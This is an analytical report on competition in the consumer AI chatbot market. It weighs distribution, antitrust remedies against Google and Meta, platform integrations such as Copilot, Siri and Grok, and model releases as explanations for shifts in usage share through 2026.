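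Zou's figures fit that pattern. About a third of the people who had used Gemini in the past month called it their primary assistant (25.4% ÷ 77.4%), compared with about two thirds for ChatGPT (58.2% ÷ 85.7%). Distribution could explain this gap by bringing Gemini many occasional users, but the survey can't show that it does. People might also try Gemini because of its reputation, or keep it for one task it does well.

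The findings on search engines suggest that putting Gemini in front of people should get many of them to try it, and that some will stay if it is better than they expected. But the size of the effect can't be applied to chatbots. In particular, Bing's 39-point gain depends on the browser automatically sending searches to it, and nothing automatically sends ChatGPT users' requests to Gemini.

### Did distribution drive Gemini's rise?

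EMARKETER argues that ChatGPT's falling share marks a shift from models to distribution, and lists Search, Gmail, Docs, Android, Nest and Chrome as products that include Gemini. But the list alone doesn't show how many people came to Gemini through those products. The argument also doesn't easily explain Claude's share. Claude had 10.3% of worldwide monthly users across apps and websites in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's figures in the same article, although Anthropic has no search engine, phone operating system or browser of its own.

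The timing gives the distribution argument some support. Google opened Gemini in Chrome to most US desktop users in September 2025, shortly before Gemini's fastest growth in web share. It had also expanded AI Mode to many more countries that summer. Some people may have got used to putting questions to Google's AI in search and then moved on to the full chatbot.

But other important entry points had little visible effect when they were introduced. Gemini became available as an Android assistant in February 2024, yet ChatGPT's web traffic grew much faster than Gemini's over the rest of that year. Samsung's new button arrived in January 2025, and by July Gemini still had less than a tenth of visits to the seven websites. A default can take time to affect usage as people replace their phones or form habits, so a delay doesn't rule out an effect. But because of such delays, we could mistakenly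 credit whichever entry point was introduced just before the rise.

Google also released a major image-editing feature in Gemini in late August 2025, just as the rise began. It gave people a reason to visit Gemini whether or not they had an Android phone. Because the image feature and the Chrome panel arrived within a month of each other, monthly worldwide totals don't show how much each contributed.

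Comparing countries gives evidence against the Chrome panel being the main cause of Gemini's growth. Google introduced the panel first in the United States, so if it had been the main cause, Gemini should have grown unusually fast there. Over the year to October 2026, Gemini's web visits rose 109% in the United States and 123% worldwide. The comparison is limited because the panel reached other countries later and Similarweb may not record its use as visits to Gemini's website.

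Android's reach explains some of the differences in Gemini's popularity between countries, but there are large exceptions. Most phones run Android in Italy, where Gemini leads, and in Vietnam, where it had 43.5% of visits to the seven websites in September 2026. iPhones are unusually common in the English-speaking countries where Gemini is weak. But Gemini is also strong in Japan, where iPhones are at least as common as Android phones, and much weaker in India, where more than 90% of phones run Android.

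These are also shares of web visits, while Android's assistant button opens an app. If Android distribution were the main cause of Gemini's growth, its effect should be clearest in app use. According to Momentic's breakdown of Similarweb data for May 2026, Gemini had 16.2 million app users and 36.3 million web users in the United States. Apps accounted for 31% of this combined total, compared with 38% for ChatGPT, whose app people have to download themselves. Similarweb may miss people who use Gemini only through the assistant button or the Google app, which weakens this evidence. Still, the data don't support the idea that Android produced Gemini's growth on the web.

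Data on visits count against the explanation that Gemini's traffic rose simply because Google sent uninterested people to its website. In October 2026, 27.8% of Gemini's visits ended immediately, not far above ChatGPT's 24.0%, whereas most visits during Copilot's spring surge did. The average visit lasted 6 minutes 19 seconds on Gemini and 6 minutes 32 seconds on ChatGPT. The October figures don't measure how new visitors behaved during Gemini's rise, but by then most people who visited the site were using it.

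Gemini's share then fell from June to October 2026, even though the main entry points remained. An unchanged default should keep bringing in users at a similar rate, so it can't easily explain the decline. Perhaps some users moved to the app, earlier features lost their appeal, or Google reduced the links to Gemini's website. Only the last would be a change in distribution.

Despite the decline, distribution may have helped Gemini by introducing it to many people who would never have sought it out, and its share in October was still far above its level a year earlier. But if distribution alone could move the market, Google should have been able to hold Gemini's share. The most plausible explanation is that Google's distribution made Gemini easier to try, while changes to Gemini itself gave people a reason to try it.

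A better test would compare similar people who got an entry point to Gemini at different times. For example, Google could compare people whose phones switched from Google Assistant to Gemini in one month with people whose phones switched three months later, and see whether the earlier group used ChatGPT less.

### What the US search case allows

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising, mainly through exclusive distribution contracts. The remedies also cover generative AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 5 December 2025, limits how Google can distribute Gemini in the United States:

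| Google may | Google may not |
|---|---|
| Pay phone makers, carriers and browser developers to install Gemini or make it the default | Sign such an agreement for more than one year |
| Pay for Gemini's placement on a particular device | Make that payment depend on placing Search, Chrome or Google Assistant, or on placing Gemini on other devices |
| License the Play Store, Maps, YouTube and other apps | Refuse to license them because a company won't install Gemini |
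| Compete with other chatbots for placement | Pay a company, or license apps to it, on the condition that it keeps rival chatbots off its devices |

Under the judgment, Google can also pay Apple to make Gemini the default in Safari or Siri, but the contract must end after a year and allow Apple to promote rival chatbots.

Under the rules, Google can still buy default placement. It can also promote Gemini in its own search engine and browser, because Mehta rejected a general ban on Google favoring its own products. He also declined to order a sale of Chrome or to require choice screens. The judgment's definition of a device excludes Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS.

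Google had argued for looser rules for Gemini than for Search. It wanted to be able to license the Maps and YouTube apps only to companies that also distributed Gemini, arguing that it had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft used similar conditions to distribute Copilot. Mehta found no evidence in the record for the claim about Microsoft, and said the remedies were meant to restore competition, not to keep Google level with its rivals.

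He included chatbots mainly because they compete with search engines when people want information. A remedy limited to search would have let Google repeat its conduct with Gemini. The judgment therefore covers AI products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. This includes the Gemini app but not, for instance, an AI tool for sorting photographs.

Mehta also rejected Google's proposal to ban only written agreements. If Google refused to license the Play Store to a phone maker that declined to install Gemini, the effect would be the same as a contract requiring the phone maker to take both.

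The remedies could also benefit OpenAI by requiring Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and license search results to them. In the first year, a competitor can use those results for up to 40% of its annual US queries. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said OpenAI, like Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, should have no difficulty renewing its qualification each year.

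The benefit of access to Google's data may be small. Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to predict that it would raise the proportion of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, with little effect on market share. They consider this analysis more speculative than the rest of their study. A chatbot company with a less developed search system than Bing's might gain more.

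The US restrictions probably don't explain Gemini's recent decline. The judgment imposing them was due to take effect on 3 February 2026, but Gemini's worldwide web share kept rising until June. Between July and October, visits to Gemini rose 2% in the United States, where the restrictions apply, but fell 2% worldwide.

### The appeals

The U.S. Department of Justice welcomed the September 2025 ruling on which the judgment rests, partly because it would keep Google from using the same tactics for generative AI (*Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*). The department later decided that the remedies did not go far enough. Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to put the ruling on hold (Bloomberg, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). The department and a group of states filed their own notices on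 3 February (Bloomberg, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

Google is challenging the finding that it broke the law and the remedies. Its central argument, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), is that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law. The government wants Google barred from paying for default placement and forced to sell Chrome. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google can use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults.

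If a ban on payments covered AI products as well as search, Google could no longer outbid OpenAI or Perplexity to get Gemini onto Samsung's phones. A sale of Chrome would remove one of the main ways people reach Gemini. Neither measure would stop Google from promoting Gemini on its own search page.

The American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, published *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* in August 2026, when Gemini's web share had already begun to fall. "Proves" is too strong, because much of Gemini's rise came before the judgment was due to take effect and so is little evidence of how well the remedies work. Growth alone also can't show that Google achieved it by unfair means.

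The appeals court had not set a date for oral argument when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* on 21 October 2026. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked the court to prioritize the case so that it could hear argument as early as 9 December. The American Economic Liberties Project had expected argument in early 2027. A decision could therefore change the rules for Gemini well before the judgment's six-year term ends.

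### A model of foreclosure

Foreclosure means weakening rivals by using control of something they need, such as an important input or a route to customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model while also running an app that competes with its customers' apps. Such a company may gain by giving those customers slower responses, tighter limits or fewer features than it gives its own app.

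Each app's quality depends partly on the AI service it receives and partly on its developer's own work. The AI company weighs the users it could win by giving rivals worse service against the fees it would lose if they left. In the model, the resulting gap between the service it gives its own app and the service it gives rivals is:

gap = (1/γ) × {αms₀[(1 − s₀) + s] − pρη/q}

The first term inside the braces is the gain from attracting users. It grows with α, the importance of the AI service to an app's quality, and with m, the company's profit margin on its own app. That app has market share s₀, and each rival has market share s. The second term is the lost income from rivals. It depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market, the quality of service q that rivals receive, and η, which measures how strongly entry responds to that quality. The parameter γ measures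 how quickly costs rise as the company provides better service.

With invented values of α = 0.5, m = 2, s₀ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the gain is 0.30. If p = 0.2, ρ = 0.9, η = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the lost income is only 0.18, so the company benefits from giving rivals worse service. Doubling η would raise the lost income to 0.36 and remove the incentive, so rivals that can easily leave are much less exposed to worse service.

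Besanson applies the model to four companies and rates Google and OpenAI as facing the conditions most favorable to foreclosure. The parameters are illustrative, with some taken from public adoption data and others based on judgment. Besanson presents the results as a comparison of risks under stated assumptions, not as estimates of how the companies behave.

This part of the model also has little relevance to Gemini's competition with ChatGPT and Claude, because they run on their own companies' models and Google can't slow them down by giving them worse access to Gemini. A product such as Perplexity, which sends requests to other companies' models, is more vulnerable, but it could reduce its dependence on any one supplier by switching among them.

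Besanson's second mechanism, routing bias, fits Google's position with consumers more closely. A company that controls an assistant or another interface can steer requests to its own service even when a rival's would suit the user better. Google decides which chatbot appears on its search page and in Chrome's panel, and the US judgment does not stop it from choosing Gemini for both.

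## Copilot, Meta AI, Siri and Grok: the results of distribution by other platforms

Several companies besides Google can put a chatbot in front of people who weren't looking for one. Microsoft controls Windows and Office, Meta controls WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, SpaceX owns X, and Apple controls the iPhone. But owning a platform doesn't appear to be enough to win regular users. There is little sign that Copilot, Meta AI and Grok have become serious rivals to ChatGPT, or that ChatGPT gained noticeably when Apple built it into Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant.

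### Many users, few regular ones

Zou's survey, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, offers the clearest comparison, because people can report using an assistant inside another product as well as on a website or in an app. These are its results for US AI users in June 2026:

| Chatbot | Used in the past month | Primary assistant | Primary users as a share of past-month users |
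|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% | 33% |
| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% | 6% |

Less popular chatbots tend to score low in the last column however good they are, because most of their users also use ChatGPT. Comparisons are fairer between chatbots that reach about the same number of people.

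Copilot and Claude are statistically tied in past-month use, but Claude has 1.7 times as many primary users, even though Anthropic has no platform to promote it. Meta AI and Grok are also about level in past-month use, but Grok has three times as many primary users, even though its social network is much smaller than Meta's. Perplexity and DeepSeek have half as many past-month users as Meta AI but about as many primary users.

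Meta's apps may well explain why a fifth of AI users had tried Meta AI that month, but few of those people depend on it. The survey could understate its use somewhat, because people who type a question into Instagram's search bar may not realize that Meta AI is answering.

### Copilot at home and at work

Microsoft has promoted Copilot heavily, building it into Windows, the Edge browser and Office programs and introducing a Copilot key for PC keyboards in 2024. Copilot received 0.7% of worldwide visits to seven chatbot websites in October 2026, but that figure excludes most of the use resulting from this strategy, so it can't show whether the strategy failed.

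The spring 2026 surge in visits to Copilot's website may have added almost no real use. Momentic suspects that the surge came from another Microsoft product. About two thirds of US visits during the surge ended immediately, so people went further into the site in only about 12 to 16 million visits a month. If a third of February's 21.5 million visits ended immediately, the same share as at Copilot's new address in October, people went further in about 14 million visits that month.

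Distribution made Copilot look popular. In May it had 23.9 million US web users, more than Claude's 20.6 million, but they made only about two visits each that month. ChatGPT's US visits in July were roughly nine for each of its web users in May. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because Similarweb estimates users and visits separately.

Momentic's growth rates imply that Copilot's website had about 18 million US visits in July, fewer than before the surge. By October the number had recovered to 21.9 million, almost exactly February's level. Four months of heavy exposure had no lasting effect on the website's traffic, though some people may have switched to Copilot in Windows.

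Visits to Copilot's website are short, averaging 2 minutes 33 seconds in October, compared with 6 minutes 32 seconds for ChatGPT. Multiplying visits by average length gives Copilot about 0.3% of the time people spent on the seven websites, less than half its share of visits. This estimate is probably too low, because the average includes visits in which the old address only forwarded people to the new one.

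Copilot's share of tasks is roughly twice as high for work as for personal matters such as advice or companionship. Zou found that 20% of Copilot users had a paid plan from an employer or school, while 8% paid for one themselves. Among ChatGPT users, the figures were 7% and 25%.

These percentages imply that about 7% of all US AI users have Copilot through an employer or school (35.0% × 20%). That is more than the 4.1% who call it their primary assistant, so this group could include all of Copilot's primary users, though the survey doesn't show whether it does. Office workers who rely on Copilot because their company bought it, and perhaps blocked the alternatives, didn't choose it as consumers, so its share of the consumer market is probably smaller than 4.1%.

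### Meta AI's billion users

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had 1 billion monthly users. The figure was higher than ChatGPT's at the time, but it combines people who use the assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and it counts someone who tapped the button once the same as someone who uses it every day.

Such a count can be far higher than the number of regular users. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 WhatsApp users talk to Meta AI every day, and another 200 try it once during the month. Meta AI would then have 210 monthly users but only about 17 on an average day, or 8% of the monthly total. For ChatGPT's app, the actual proportion in December 2025 was 43.5%, according to the Sensor Tower data that Cohen and colleagues used. Meta has not published a comparable daily figure, so the Meta AI numbers here are only illustrative.

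Meta AI's separate app is a better sign of deliberate use, because people have to download it. In Apptopia's data for June 2026, the app had 15% of daily US users across the chatbot apps compared. That is hard to reconcile with Zou's survey from the same month, in which 0.6% of people called Meta AI their primary assistant.

Apptopia's user counts look much too low in general, which makes its shares unreliable. People may open the Meta AI app often for small things, such as making a picture, and do their other tasks elsewhere. Or they may not be using the chatbot at all, because Meta's smart glasses use the same app for their settings and photos. The app was growing quickly in Similarweb's data too, so Meta AI may be gaining users who don't yet rely on it.

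### Grok and X

Grok began inside X, where people can ask it about the posts they are reading. It has had its own website since January 2025. The site's traffic grew quickly at first, reaching 326 million visits worldwide in March 2026, but fell 37% to 203.8 million by October. Total visits to the seven websites rose slightly over the same period.

X still had the same owner and still offered Grok to its users, so a loss of distribution can't easily explain the decline. Gemini's share also changed while its platform stayed the same. These figures don't show whether X changed how it links to Grok's website or whether more people used Grok inside X.

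Visitors to Grok's website stay longer than visitors to any other chatbot's site. Their average visit lasted 10 minutes 3 seconds in October, which gave Grok about 3% of the time spent on the seven sites, compared with 1.9% of the visits. In February the average visit lasted almost 13 minutes and included 21.4 page views, compared with 9.3 in October.

Momentic suspects that these figures include activity other than chatting, and warns that Grok's traffic is hard to separate from X's. If the figures do include other activity, part of the decline since March could be in browsing. Grok's chatbot use would then have fallen by less than 37%, but its earlier growth would also have been less impressive than it seemed.

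### When exposure leads to regular use

In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the people who came to prefer Bing had first used it daily for their own searches. Someone who lands on Copilot's website and leaves immediately doesn't use it long enough to learn how good it is.

A default search engine also handles searches that people were going to make anyway, while most embedded assistants are added to products that people use for something else. A person opens WhatsApp to write to a friend, and the Meta AI button is useful only if they have a question and don't think of ChatGPT first.

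People are more likely to use an assistant habitually if the product it is built into supplies both the task and the material. Copilot can summarize the document that is open in Word, so a worker doesn't have to copy it into another chatbot. Grok can explain a post on X to the person reading it. This would explain Copilot's higher share of work tasks, and perhaps Grok's lead over Meta AI among primary users.

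Being built into another platform can also limit what people use an assistant for. Someone who asks Grok about posts on X every evening has no particular reason to ask it for help with a tax form. People will also learn to ignore a well-placed assistant if its answers are poor.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Workplace users differ from other people in many ways, including what software their employers allow. Microsoft or Meta could test the explanation directly by removing the assistant for a random group of users for a few months, then comparing their use of each chatbot with that of other users.

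### ChatGPT and Gemini inside Siri

Apple instead relied on other companies' models. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports that OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2024 that made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system. The integration reached iPhones that December. Users had to turn it on, and Siri normally asked for permission before passing a request to ChatGPT, so this placement was weaker than a default.

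In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a separate, multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a more capable Siri, on Gemini. Under this deal Google supplies technology for a product that carries Apple's name, whereas under the first deal people knew they were asking ChatGPT.

Whose product a request counts as therefore depends on whether an analyst counts chatbots or the models behind them:

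| Where a person asks | Whose chatbot or assistant it is | Whose model produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Windows | Microsoft | OpenAI or Microsoft |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Meta | Meta |
| Grok in X | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| ChatGPT through Siri | OpenAI, reached through Apple | OpenAI |
| Siri with Gemini-based models | Apple | Apple, building on Google's technology |

The middle column is the right one for measuring consumer market share because it identifies the company that has the relationship with the user. That company can change the model's supplier without any action by the user. The last column matters more for questions about dependence on a few model developers. OpenAI is stronger by that measure than ChatGPT's share suggests, because its models also produce some of Copilot's answers.

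None of the uses in the table adds a visit to a chatbot's own website. A Gemini-based Siri would not raise Gemini's share of web visits or app sessions either, and could lower that share if iPhone owners asked Siri simple questions instead of Gemini.

There is no good direct evidence of how much Siri added to ChatGPT's use. If Siri introduced many people to ChatGPT, some of them should later have visited the website. But ChatGPT's share of worldwide web visits, excluding the newly launched DeepSeek, hardly changed between December 2024 and February 2025, and it later fell sharply. ChatGPT might have lost more share without Siri, but any help from Siri was far too small to offset the growth of ChatGPT's rivals.

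OpenAI also depended on Apple, a partner whose interests were diverging from its own. In July, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* that Apple had accused OpenAI of using stolen confidential information to speed up its work on hardware. A chatbot company that reaches people through another company's phones can lose that access for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's popularity.

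### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp lets businesses connect their own software to it through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used it to offer their chatbots as contacts that people could message. In October 2025 Meta decided to end this use for every general-purpose assistant except its own.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta introduces a policy against rival general-purpose assistants |
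| December 2025 | Italy's competition authority orders Meta to suspend the policy there; the European Commission opens its own investigation |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect |
| February 2026 | The Commission sets out its preliminary case for interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals, but for a fee |
| April 2026 | The Commission says it intends to order Meta to restore access |
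| May 2026 | Meta offers one month of free access |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |

*Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (Hancock) reports the offer of a free month. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) gives the Commission's reasons. The Commission found that "at first sight" Meta had held a dominant position in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and had abused it by closing an interface that it had built for outside companies and previously kept open to them. It considered the fee equivalent to the ban in practice.

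Meta objected that the order lets some of the world's largest companies, including OpenAI, use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach" at the expense of paying European businesses and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission has since released the full decision. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected three further arguments: that rivals don't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

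Meta has a point about need, at least for the biggest rival, since ChatGPT plainly didn't need WhatsApp to survive. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 50 million people used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Even if all 50 million had used it there every week and nowhere else, they would have been about 6% of the total.

The argument is much weaker for small companies. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), the Commission's competition chief, named two little-known assistants, Luzia and Poke, alongside ChatGPT and Perplexity. A start-up without a famous brand may find it far easier to persuade people to message a new contact than to download a new app. Ribera argued that the market might already have tipped toward one company by the time an ordinary investigation ended, as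 other digital markets had.

PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* attributes the urgency partly to network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people join it. This fits WhatsApp itself very well but chatbots less so, since a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when their friends use it too. Habit is probably a better argument, because people who get used to Meta AI while nothing else is available on WhatsApp may not look for an alternative later.

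So far there is little evidence that the ban changed market shares. ChatGPT lost share of web visits in early 2026, but it had been losing share since the previous autumn, and the share it lost went to Gemini and Claude. In the United States, hardly anyone relied mainly on Meta AI five months after the ban took effect. This is weak evidence about Europe, though, because WhatsApp is less central to daily life in the United States.

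The Commission did not need to prove such an effect, because interim measures require only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It rarely uses these powers, and before this order had last done so in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

The order gives rivals back the terms that applied before October 2025, including free service messages, which are the replies a business sends to people who have written to it. It does not decide whether Meta broke the law, and it lasts until the main investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

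### The lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

Elon Musk's X and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. They alleged that the Siri partnership helped Apple monopolize smartphones and OpenAI monopolize chatbots. MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025) reports that X and xAI accused Apple of refusing to integrate Grok and giving the apps of ChatGPT's rivals less prominence. They also said the partnership deprived Grok of data from iPhone users' requests.

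Apple and OpenAI replied that their agreement was not exclusive and did not prevent Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri. Even if that is true, offering only ChatGPT for long enough could affect Grok much as an exclusive contract would. But a company can also have ordinary reasons for starting with one partner, such as the quality of that partner's product or the work of adding a second.

Musk's companies asked for an injunction and triple damages. To win, they would have to show that their losses came from reduced competition and not merely from people preferring ChatGPT, which JURIST considers a significant hurdle. Grok's traffic doesn't make this easier to show, because its share of worldwide visits to the seven websites rose from 1.0% in February 2025 to 3.5% in January 2026, while ChatGPT was available in Siri and Grok was not. Some of that rise reflects the recent opening of Grok's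 own website, and Grok might have grown faster with Apple's help. Its share later declined, with no obvious link to Siri.

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. He warned that the brief order was not a judgment on the merits, according to Reuters' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025) reported that Pittman had already put the trial on a four-week docket beginning on 19 October 2026.

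Apple left the case before then. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs, now X and SpaceXAI, told the court that they had resolved their claims against Apple, and Pittman permanently dismissed those claims at their request (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Apple paid anything or promised Grok a place on the iPhone.

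The claims against OpenAI remained. OpenAI quickly asked to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the rest of the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had agreed to integrate Grok, for example, OpenAI could have cited that as evidence that its own agreement with Apple did not exclude competitors. The court refused the request because it found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

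## Model quality and new releases

Distribution can't explain why Claude gets far more web visits than Copilot. Another common explanation is that people move to whichever chatbot has the best model. Companies release new models every few months, so researchers can check whether use changed after each release, although other things usually changed at the same time.

### How a better model could win users

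A visible new ability, such as editing a photo from a one-line instruction, gives people a reason to try a chatbot. They will keep using it only if it is better than the alternatives at something they do often.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million regular users who each visit it 9 times a month, or 90 million visits in all. A new feature brings in 20 million newcomers who visit 3 times each, raising that month's total to 150 million. If 5% of the newcomers become regular users, monthly visits settle at 99 million, and the release appears as a temporary spike on a chart. If 40% do, monthly visits rise to 162 million, more than in the month of the release.

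A better model can also bring existing users back more often. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank study (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), compares release dates with traffic estimates from the data firm Semrush. Gemini's visits per user declined in mid-2024, and its traffic picked up again after Google released the Gemini 2.0 models in early 2025. Over the year to May 2025, its visits rose 182% but its users only 6.5%, so the average user visited about 2.6 times as often.

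Semrush's estimates of Gemini's traffic look low, however. They put Gemini's visits at 3% of ChatGPT's in April 2025, while Similarweb's figures for May imply almost 10%.

### Why benchmark scores predict use poorly

Companies usually announce a new model with its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in software. Momentic lists the scores of the flagship models that companies offered in May 2026. The last column shows each chatbot's share of worldwide visits to the seven websites that month:

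| Chatbot and model | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | Share of web visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 93.6% | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude (Claude Opus 4.8) | 93.6% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 90.1% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Grok (Grok 4.20) | 88.5% | 76.7% | 2.4% |

ChatGPT's and Claude's models had almost identical scores, but ChatGPT had nearly six times as many visits. The scores are still somewhat useful, since the three most popular chatbots also had the three best science scores. A company with a clearly worse model would probably struggle. But a difference of a point or two can't explain much of the gap in popularity between models that are all good enough for most requests.

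Most people also don't have a paid plan, and free versions often come with a weaker model than the one that earned the score, or tight limits on using it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* found that 32% of ChatGPT's US users, 34% of Claude's and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan, including plans from an employer or school.

Cost matters even to paying customers. In July 2026, businesses using Ramp's credit cards put 8% of their spending on Anthropic models towards the expensive Fable 5, compared with 28% for Opus 4.8, according to Ramp billing data cited by Willison (2026).

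The test problems also differ from most of what people ask chatbots. The Information reported an OpenAI study in which 73% of ChatGPT queries in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Most of those queries were requests for information that people might otherwise have looked up on Google. Someone looking for a recipe is unlikely to notice which model is better at graduate-level science.

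No company published either score for the flagship models it released in September and October 2026. Developers now emphasize tests of longer tasks, such as operating a computer, and they don't all report the same tests.

### Six releases compared

The next table shows how each chatbot's share of worldwide visits to the same seven websites changed around a major release. The figures come from Momentic, except for DeepSeek's starting share, which is a rough calculation from its daily visits.

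| Release | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Under 1% (December 2024) | 12.1% (February) | About 4% (August) |
| ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025 | 76.5% (February) | 79.0% (May) | About 78% (July) |
| Gemini's image model, August 2025 | 9.5% (July) | 14.0% (October) | Overlaps with Gemini 3 |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | 14.0% (October) | 23.3% (January 2026) | 27.4% (April) |
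| Three Claude models, September and October 2026 | 9.8% (September) | 11.7% (October) | Too recent |
| GPT-6.1 Sol in ChatGPT, September 2026 | 57.4% (September) | 56.6% (October) | Too recent |

### DeepSeek's spike

DeepSeek launched its phone app on 10 January 2025 and released R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, on 20 January. DeepSeek's website averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December, according to Similarweb's *DeepSeek Explodes on the AI Scene, Challenging ChatGPT*, and had 6.2 million on 24 January. TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long* reports that visits peaked at 49 million on 28 January. Three days later they had fallen 40%, to 29.2 million.

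*DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls R1 the first publicly released model to match the reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also charged developers over 90% less for the text it produced. But the launch also became worldwide news when the app topped Apple's App Store ranking and the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell 17%, and many people probably tried the app out of curiosity.

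The people who tried DeepSeek in January 2025 don't seem to have left ChatGPT to do so. ChatGPT had 117.5 million visits on Friday 24 January and 121.9 million on the following Friday, after DeepSeek's peak. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) found the same pattern in website traffic from 135 countries. Chinese chatbots' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months, while traffic to American chatbots kept growing steadily. DeepSeek didn't take traffic from other Chinese chatbots either. This looks much more like market expansion than diversion, although American chatbots might have grown even faster without DeepSeek.

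Zhou and colleagues blame the decline on DeepSeek's service. The company kept as many chips as it could for research, which left few for running its models. Developers who used its service often waited many seconds for an answer to begin, and the model could take in less text at once than most rivals. Meanwhile, use of DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers grew almost twentyfold. Those customers were mostly developers, but their behavior suggests that the model was still attractive despite the problems with DeepSeek's own service.

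Government restrictions may have contributed to DeepSeek's decline. According to IBM's *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local*, countries including Italy, Australia, South Korea and Canada banned or restricted R1 over security and privacy concerns. But interest also faded in China, where those restrictions didn't apply. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* cites QuestMobile data showing that average monthly downloads fell more than 72% from 81 million in the first quarter of 2025. Downloads drop after a launch, though, because people who have an app don't need to download it again.

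DeepSeek's website had about 355 million visits in October 2025, nearly 40 times as many as in December 2024. R1 therefore produced a lasting gain, although in share of visits that gain was about a third of the February peak.

### Two image generators

OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and people filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. ChatGPT's share of web visits rose between February and May, but only because DeepSeek's spike was fading, and ChatGPT's share fell if DeepSeek is excluded.

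The other rivals were improving too. Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same month, and Grok's new website was growing. The image generator may also have attracted people mainly to the phone app, which these shares leave out. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. The web data therefore show only that the feature didn't increase ChatGPT's lead on the web, not that it failed.

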